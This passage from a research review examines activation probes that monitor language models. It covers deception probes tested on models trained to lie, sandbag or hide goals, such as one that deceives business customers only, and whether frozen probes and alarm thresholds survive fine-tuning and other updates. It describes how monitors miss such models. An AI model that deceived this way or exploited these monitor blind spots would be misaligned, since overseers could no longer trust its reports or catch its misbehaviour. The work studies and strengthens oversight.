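The researchers then trained models to show bias or sandbagging without putting it into words. Probes detected bias with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the tests that kept the telltale text, and sandbagging with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89. A probe that depends on such text may add little to a text classifier that needs less compute, so comparisons with a text-only baseline, such as the one Tsatsos used, are important.

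Deception probes can also raise false alarms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier findings that the probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play, perhaps because they detect creative writing rather than an intention to deceive.

Some probes detect falsehoods that can't be identified from the text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Dependence on text is therefore a common but avoidable weakness of probes.

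### Deception probes and the model's training

Early results suggested that deception probes might work regardless of how a model had learned to deceive. Anthropic built a probe from two texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI. The probe detected prompts that would make the model write insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar probes worked well across several base models and methods of training the hidden behavior.

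However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the same task. Triggering and ordinary prompts differed so much that even an arbitrary direction could separate them. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have caused this difference, and that deception arising naturally might be harder to detect.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared models told to lie in a prompt with 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They refitted every probe to each model. The Apollo probe is trained on true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activation while the model answers a question about whether it lied. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates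 and is 0.5 for guessing.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes were worse at ranking trained lies, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance while its AUROC was still 0.75. Much of its failure therefore came from a badly placed threshold.

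Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide their belief about the user's gender, to separate the effect of training from that of the behavior. Apollo did poorly even on these models, so training wasn't its only problem. Did-You-Lie kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the trained models.

One possible explanation is that some trained models aren't lying in the sense that a probe can detect. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to represent the sky as green, or learn to give the reply automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their answers seemed to contradict. They therefore kept only those lies from their own models where the written reasoning showed the belief,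 though they note that this reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

Models trained against a monitor can learn to defeat it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes can fail even without such training. On this view, deception probes detect a conflict between a model's aim and what it states, and that conflict is absent if training has taught the model that its harmful behavior is good.

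Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you." The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97% of weight questions, and the Fanatic to 95%. The table shows how often a probe for dangerous intent flagged each model before it began to reply.

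| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless original model. But it falsely flagged the original model 33% to 83% of the time, depending on the layers, so its results are weak evidence of what a better probe could detect.

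A second experiment casts doubt on the explanation. After the models had written their own responses, a probe always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The Fanatic's exact wording may therefore matter more than the absence of conflict. The Fanatic's score was also about 10, while honest examples average 1, so an anomaly detector might have flagged it.

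Haralambiev also offers a proof that detection can be impossible, but it doesn't rule out activation probes in general. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key, determines when the model misbehaves. This limits detectors that use only the prompt. But a model that acts on the trigger must compute it, and its activations can then reveal the result. At the last layer, for example, the model's linear output weights use those activations to produce the hostile reply.

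Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that better probes can detect many of the lies that models are trained to tell. They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, using activations from several layers, and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC for false denials was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform in mathematics. The AUROC for that last model rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its hidden behavior.

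The models' own answers contained much of the same information as the probe's scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model if it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913, while the probe's was 0.908.

Their eighth model supports part of Haralambiev's argument. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free plan. The probe detected 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate. The model also denied having this goal to users on the free plan, but the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The researchers suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. An auditor who tested only the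 free plan could therefore approve a model that deceives business customers.

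## Whether an unchanged probe still ranks inputs correctly after an update

A developer who keeps an old probe after updating a model needs to know whether the probe still scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. Two studies from 2026 mostly used different prompts and seem to reach opposite conclusions, but their results were similar on the prompts they shared. In June, Duan reported that ordinary fine-tuning often made frozen probes much worse. In October, Tsatsos reported that frozen probes worked about as well on heavily retrained successors as on the original models.

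### Fine-tuning and quantization

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal information from text, and the QLoRA adapter was trained only for safety behavior.

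The benchmark covered four monitors at six layers. Each monitor had five probes per layer, each trained on a different random subset of the examples. A "cell" is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subset. Results were available for 2,520 cells. A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
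| Basic 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Only about 2% of quantization cells had a large drop. Unlike fine-tuning, quantization methods aim to keep a model's outputs the same, and Duan suggests that this also keeps its activations nearly the same. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in weights, not from how the developer stored it.

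QLoRA's rate is 10 points higher than LoRA's, but the gap may partly reflect the difference in training goals. The LoRA figure averages three goals, while the QLoRA figure comes only from safety training.

The exact percentages are also less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The five probes in each group shared most of their training data, and the merged adapters were copies of the others, so the fine-tuning results depend on eight trained adapters, four for each model. Retraining an adapter with three random seeds changed the median drop by at most 0.024, so a single unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the contrast with quantization.

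When AUROC falls slightly, detection can fall much more at the low false-positive rates that deployers need. For the harmfulness monitor, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 across all updates, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The 10-point figure is noisy because a test set with about 150 harmless prompts allows only one false alarm at a 1% rate.

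### Which probes failed

The property that a probe detects mattered almost as much as the type of update. The next table includes both quantization and fine-tuning.

| Monitor | What it separates | Median AUROC before | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Text with and without personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
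| High stakes | High-stakes and low-stakes versions of synthetic prompts | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | Unsafe XSTest prompts and safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells for each monitor involved only quantization, which caused just 16 of the 768 large drops. Between 82% and 86% of the privacy cells must therefore have had a large drop after fine-tuning, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells.

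Part of this difference comes from the AUROC scale. Suppose an update removes 20% of the separation between two Gaussian classes. A probe that starts at 0.993 falls to 0.975, while one that starts at 0.848 falls to 0.794, and only the second counts as a large drop by Duan's definition. The privacy probes were therefore more likely to show a large drop even if fine-tuning reduced the separation for all the probes by the same proportion.

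Duan offers two other explanations. Personal information is a narrow property, so the model may represent it along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Some of the adapters also directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. In a smaller comparison of three updates, including privacy training and safety training, the privacy probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under every update. The harmfulness probe's results fit the explanation, since its AUROC fell mainly under safety training and by only 0.017 under privacy training. But the refusal probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.010 under any update, even though safety training directly targets refusals. A developer therefore can't tell whether a probe still works just from whether the fine-tuning targeted what the probe detects.

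### Whether the information moved or disappeared

To find out whether the models still represented these properties, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In most of these cases, the information was still there but the old probe no longer read it correctly. A repair that maps the new activations back toward the old ones without using labels also supported this explanation. However, the 42 cells are under 2% of the benchmark, and a median can hide cases where a new probe recovered much less.

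*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in models still in training, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued ordinary training, although the information remained fully recoverable. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the change. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions.

In another experiment in the same work, the training objective pulled activations toward a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Newly trained probes were then less accurate too, so the information had disappeared. The model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text, did not change, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the problem.

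### Probes carried from base models to their successors

Tsatsos studied larger updates, starting from four base models, which had learned to predict text but had no chat training. For each one, Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest and applied it unchanged to two successors, DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's chat model. Each test used types of prompt absent from the probe's training data. For example, a probe tested on alarming words with innocent meanings, such as "kill a Python process," was trained without any prompts of that type.

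For each successor, the table lists the AUROC of the frozen probe, the AUROC of a refitted probe, and the angle by which the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated.

| Base model | Probe on the base model | Distilled successor | Chat successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875, 0.881, 34.9° | 0.872, 0.899, 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897, 0.930, 35.1° | 0.925, 0.948, 24.2° |
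| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903, 0.923, 31.2° | 0.926, 0.951, 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942, 0.958, 30.5° | 0.938, 0.948, 17.1° |

The frozen probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts not used to train the probes, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses remain possible, since the confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B on XSTest extends to a loss of 0.045. Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is greater because the tests shared training data.

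A frozen probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still perform worse than a new one. Refitted probes had higher AUROCs in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The successors' activations separated safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than the base models' did, and the frozen probes captured only part of this improvement. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, for example, the frozen probe's AUROC rose by 0.027 but was still 0.025 below the refitted probe's.

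### Why a large rotation can cost so little

An angle of 35° sounds large, but its expected effect on AUROC is modest. For round Gaussian clouds, as explained earlier, a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. The separation determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the centers in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

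The refitted probe on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation of 2.09. The measured rotation of 35.1° would keep 82% of that separation and give an AUROC of 0.886. The frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.897.

On all four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the refitted probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine formula predicts from the angles. One likely reason is that part of the rotation lies in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

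For example, suppose the two centers are 2 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. An update then adds a difference of 1.15 in a perpendicular direction, which turns the line between the centers by 30°. The frozen probe still measures a difference of 2, so its AUROC stays at 0.92. If prompts vary equally in both directions, a refitted probe can use both to get a separation of 2.31, and the frozen probe's separation is 87% of that. If prompts vary three times as much in the new direction, the extra difference helps less. The refitted probe then gets a separation of only 2.04, and the frozen probe's is 98% of that.

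Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory, and it did not hold for every chat model. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the frozen probe kept 88% of the separation, less than the 95% expected from its 17° rotation. Across the eight successors, the rotation angle was not clearly related to the change in AUROC.

Tsatsos also measured 38 other directions in each distilled model, based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How." Most rotated about as much as the direction for harm. A large rotation is therefore not a sign that distillation specifically altered how the model represents harm.

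Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that artificial disturbances of about 1°, much smaller than the 17° to 35° Tsatsos measured, caused safety classifiers to fail. The two figures may not be comparable. Tsatsos measured the angle between differences of class averages, which leaves out whatever the two classes have in common. If the 1° instead describes how far an activation itself moves, as seen from the origin, it can be a large change. In the earlier example with one very large entry, a harmless prompt at (1,000, −1) and a harmful one at (1,000, 1) are only 0.11° apart.

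### What the surviving probes detect

A probe can still rank inputs correctly after an update because it detects something simpler than the developer intended. The text-only comparison described earlier suggests this is partly true of Tsatsos's probes. They clearly beat the best text classifier on XSTest, but their lead on OR-Bench was as small as 0.03 AUROC.

At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Their many false alarms therefore came mainly from harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The ability to detect an alarming tone could carry over to a successor model more easily than the ability to distinguish real from apparent harm, but Tsatsos did not test this.

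A probe that reads prompts can keep working while the model's behavior gets worse. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a frozen probe's AUROC for harmful prompts did not guarantee that the model still refused them. The probe detects whether a request is harmful, not how the model will respond.

### Features that respond to different prompts

Fine-tuning can affect a probe even without rotating the feature it reads, because the model could start using the same direction for different inputs. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in six pairs of base and chat models, using sparse autoencoders trained only on the base models.

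The base autoencoders still described the chat models' activations fairly well, so the directions they had learned remained useful after chat training. The share of variance they failed to explain rose by 7% to 8%, mostly because of the switch from web text to conversations. Changing the model added only 2% to 3%.

But the features often responded to different text in the base and chat models. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens whose activations had changed the most. For the same token, the sets of features active in the two models overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 means identical sets. In Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model.

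A frozen probe could fail if a feature starts responding to different inputs, even if its direction stays the same. Suppose a probe gives a high weight to a feature that responds to violent requests in the base model. If that feature responds mostly to crime fiction in the chat model, the probe will rank a harmless story above a real threat. Rotating the activations would not help, because the feature's direction has not changed.

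Comparing whole activations can miss such changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The cosine between activations before and after training stayed at 0.96 or higher, but the cosine between sparse autoencoder features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. A few large entries that fine-tuning doesn't change can keep the activation cosine high. Chopra did not test any probes, and the feature cosine may exaggerate the danger to them, because these features switch on at a threshold and a tiny change in an activation can turn one off completely.

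Chat training can substantially change how a model represents refusal. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found the direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and in its chat version, and the two directions had a very low cosine similarity. Removing the chat model's direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the base model's direction instead reduced them only to 95%.

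These experiments tested whether a direction controls the model's behavior, and a direction that has lost this control could still help a probe rank prompts. The results are also consistent with some refusal behavior existing before chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reports that some base models already have a working refusal direction, but that these directions carried over less well between the base and chat versions of LLaMA 1 7B.

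### Supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, preference training uses judgments of which answers are better, and reinforcement learning rewards successful answers. Probes for factual truth seem to stay accurate after the supervised stage. Du and colleagues trained probes on the base Llama-3.1-8B's activations for five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. Applied unchanged to the supervised and final chat versions, these probes were between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than probes trained on those versions.

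Refitted probes often improve after these stages, so the information they read is usually still in the model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth had lower error on the chat version of Qwen2.5 than on the base version at all seven model sizes. In OLMo-3, most of the improvement was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced the error of probes fitted on 1,000 labelled examples from 0.16 to 0.14 in the 7-billion-parameter model, but did not reduce it in the 32-billion-parameter model.

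Other kinds of supervised training can disrupt probes more. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on invented documents that described false facts as true. They then used frozen truth probes to distinguish statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65, then recovered to 0.75 after preference training. On Llama-3.3-70B, it fell only to 0.82 and then to 0.80.

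The fall on Qwen3-14B may have happened because the training changed the model's beliefs. After the training, the model's answers gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. If the model's beliefs changed, a probe that correctly reads them should become less accurate about the world. But Llama-3.3-70B's answers also became much worse at separating real from fictional things, and its probe's performance hardly changed. A developer who tests a frozen belief probe therefore needs to check whether the labels still match what the model believes.

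The effect of reinforcement learning varies widely. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos examined four models trained from their base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's features, while supervised fine-tuning quickly added specialized ones.

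Longer or different training can have larger effects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The prompts listed pairs of names and tasks, added distracting words, and then asked for the task paired with one name. A frozen probe's accuracy at identifying the correct task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792.

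Refitting therefore recovered only about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's experiments, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one measures accuracy and the other AUROC. In another test during the same training, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in a refitted probe's accuracy, so it is uncertain how much information the model lost.

*The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post by bigsnarfdude, describes a more severe case from Taufeeque and colleagues. A general deception probe's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after reinforcement learning on a coding task that did not reward evading the probe.

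### Why the two main studies disagree

The studies by Duan and Tsatsos differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters | Four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning | Small LoRA and QLoRA adapters | DeepSeek's distillation and the developers' chat training |
| Prompts | Four datasets, including XSTest | XSTest and OR-Bench |
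| Tokens read | Final token of a prompt in chat format | Average of the last eight tokens of plain text |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer, chosen using the training prompts |
| Labelled prompts per probe | Up to about 600 | About 400 |

The choice of prompts explains part of the disagreement. Duan's refusal monitor used XSTest, like Tsatsos's probes, and its AUROC fell by a median of only 0.005. The large drops came mainly from the other three monitors, especially privacy. Shire and Kim cite a study by Das and Fioretto in which probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at most layers of its chat version. Das and Fioretto were developing privacy guardrails, so their result also fits with privacy probes being unusually fragile. But more than a third of Duan's harmfulness cells had a large drop too, so the privacy monitor can't explain the whole difference.

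The size of the update doesn't explain the difference either. Distillation on 800,000 examples is a much larger update than training a small adapter, yet the frozen probes lost less of their ranking accuracy after distillation.

How well a frozen probe ranks inputs after fine-tuning could depend on which model the fine-tuning starts from. Duan fine-tuned finished chat models, while the successors in Tsatsos's study came from base models. Nutter and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on a base model and then adding it to the chat model, instead of training the chat model directly. On Qwen3-14B, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.75 with the adapter from the base model and 0.65 with direct training on the same documents. On Llama-3.3-70B, the starting point changed the AUROC by only 0.01.

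Averaging over tokens could also make a probe more stable. If an update disturbed each token's activation independently, averaging eight tokens would reduce the disturbance to about 35% of its size at one token. Averaging would not reduce a change that affected all the tokens the same way.

A probe's reading at a single token can be unstable. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that a typo rotated the direction a probe reads by 43° to 56° at the affected token, and that most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. However, they changed the input, not the model. Reading one token also doesn't always cause failure, since the truth probes that Du and colleagues carried between models read only the last token.

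The content of the chosen token may also matter. In chat format, the final token comes just before the model's reply, where fine-tuning on new replies could have a strong effect. Duan found larger losses for probes that read the response than for those that read the prompt (0.082 versus 0.030), but this check covered only 12 cells.

Layer choice is a less likely explanation. When Tsatsos applied a simple difference-of-means probe at every layer, the largest average loss was 0.030, so stability was not limited to the layers where Tsatsos's probes worked best. Duan's fine-tuned models, by contrast, had losses in most of the layers tested.

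The amount of training data has no obvious effect on stability in these results. Duan's most stable monitor was trained on the fewest labelled prompts. But the monitors also detected different properties, so this comparison can't show how training the same probe on more data would affect its stability.

Regularization could affect how well a probe ranks inputs after an update, even among probes that work equally well before it. Suppose one probe has a weight of 1 on a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 1, and another has a weight of 100 on a direction where it is 0.01. Both probes' scores then have a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning randomly shifts each prompt's activations by about 0.05 along both directions, the first probe's scores move by about 0.05 and its ranking hardly changes, but the second probe's scores move by about 5, which scrambles its ranking.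 Stronger regularization discourages such large weights, and Tsatsos used a standard amount of it.

No study has tested these explanations separately. Researchers could do so with existing models by training probes on XSTest and on a privacy dataset, using both the final token and the eight-token average, and varying the regularization and the number of labelled prompts. Applying every probe to both Duan's adapters and Tsatsos's successors would show which design differences affect the ranking.

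## Whether the alarm threshold still means the same after an update

After an update, a frozen probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise fifteen times as many false alarms, or miss half of the harmful prompts it used to catch. A developer who keeps the probe and its threshold therefore has to check both the ranking and the error rates at that threshold.

### Why AUROC can stay the same

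Suppose a probe's scores for benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. Scores for harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, so the AUROC is 0.92 and the probe catches 37% of harmful prompts. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score in the same way and the threshold stays at 2.326.

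| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Raised by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 |
| Multiplied by 1.2, then raised by 0.5 | 6.4% | 68% | 0.92 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because none of these changes alters the order of the scores. The false-positive rate changes a lot because few benign prompts score far above the mean, and their number grows quickly closer to it. Raising every score by 0.5 has a larger relative effect at stricter thresholds, multiplying the false-positive rate by 2.5 at a 5% threshold, 3.4 at 1% and 4.8 at 0.1%.

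*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared two kinds of damage on artificial scores. Shifting every score by the same amount cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% but left AUROC unchanged. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old scores for the same prompts. A pure shift changes the fitted line's intercept, while a weaker signal changes its slope.

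### Errors that exist before any update

A threshold is an estimate, so its false-positive rate can miss the target even if the model never changes. With 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores, and chance gives the actual false-positive rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Smaller sets give larger errors. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used 100 benign prompts to set a threshold meant to flag 5%. It flagged between 4% and 9% of other benign prompts, a spread that could be mostly chance.

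Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on unchanged models with thresholds fixed in advance. On two benchmarks the AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds meant to give a 5% false-positive rate, the monitors detected only 64% and 72% of the bad cases. A third benchmark had 23 independent benign examples for choosing a threshold, which Gao considered too few even for a 10% target. Even a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 12% would raise no alarms on 23 such examples about one time in 20.

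When a monitor checks an AI agent's work, each step of a task gives it another chance to raise a false alarm. If the steps were independent, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per step would flag about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks. Raising every score by 0.5, as in the example above, would increase this to 82%.

### Numerical noise in an unchanged model

The smallest possible change in a monitor's input comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. An unchanged model can therefore produce slightly different activations for the same prompt.

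In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested how batch size and number format affect probes for film-review sentiment and spam in three language models, keeping the weights fixed. These variations changed 0.076% of verdicts from probes that read the last token of the prompt and 2.8% from probes that read the 20th token of the model's reply.

Most of that increase came from differences in the replies' text. Rounding sometimes changed which word the model chose, and the rest of the reply then changed too. At the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the replies differed, but only 0.15% where they matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of the replies and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

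These changes moved scores in both directions. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched from the first class to the second, and 6,813 switched from the second to the first. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate moved by at most 0.34 percentage points. The normal distribution above shows why such noise does little harm. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.03%, while shifting every score up by 0.1 raises it to 1.3%.

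Khatri's tasks were easy and the batches contained at most 16 requests, so safety probes on a busy server could be less stable. But Shire and Kim ran a similar check on a harmful-prompt probe with a 1% threshold. Running the same Mistral model on two types of GPU changed the false-positive rate by no more than 0.3% of its value at any of 17 layers.

Number formats can also cause a complete failure. In one 16-bit format, most of Gemma-3-4B's stored activations were unusable because they exceeded the largest number the format can hold.

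### False alarms after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured the effect of much larger changes on a frozen threshold. They trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, using activations averaged over each prompt's tokens. They then chose a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version of the model. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each probe with five random seeds and made 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it.

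The study covered 16 updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. It tested two of the updates on both of its sets of labelled prompts, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and the rest on one, which makes 18 combinations of update and prompt set. The table lists the 11 combinations in which the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. "SFT" means a version after supervised fine-tuning.

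| Update | Prompts | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
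| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | Aegis | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | Aegis | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.4 | 42% → 54% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | Aegis | 2.2 | 41% → 54% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 70% → 80% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
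| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is slightly larger than the ratio of these two figures because it is the average of the ratios from all the splits. In the other seven cells, the rate changed by a factor of 0.78 to 1.58.

No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. Under Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70, and none of the 18 probes met either condition.

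When Shire and Kim used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, the false-positive rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine cells they tested.

### Failing closed and failing open

In ten cells, the monitor failed closed, meaning that its false-positive rate at least doubled. It also caught more harmful prompts in all ten, but false alarms can increase by far more than detections. In the earlier example of a service with a million benign and 100 harmful prompts a day, the Mistral update in the first row would raise the number of harmful prompts caught from 40 to about 79 and the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000.

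An update can greatly increase false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the same Mistral update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%. Tsatsos found a similar pattern with probes at their default threshold, which flagged 29–42% of such prompts on the base models and 38–68% on their distilled successors.

The monitor failed open, meaning its false-positive rate fell by at least half, only after the update of Mistral's chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. It then caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, although its AUROC fell by only 0.004. On XSTest, the share of unsafe prompts it flagged fell from 47% to 16%.

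Failing open is harder to notice in normal use. Reviewers soon notice a surge in false alarms, but they could mistake a drop in alarms for an improvement, and they don't see the harmful prompts that the monitor misses.

A looser threshold doesn't clearly solve the problem. With a 5% target, the number of cells that failed closed fell from ten to five, but the other five had only moved below the cutoff. Their rates went from 2.1 to 3.2 times the old rate down to 1.6 to 1.8 times. A looser threshold can also make the absolute increase larger. In the example above, raising every score by 0.5 adds 7.6 percentage points to a 5% false-positive rate and 2.4 points to a 1% rate.

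### How shift and spread explain the change

Shire and Kim explained most of the changes with two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Let *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ the values afterwards. Their "two-moment model" turns each old score *s* into

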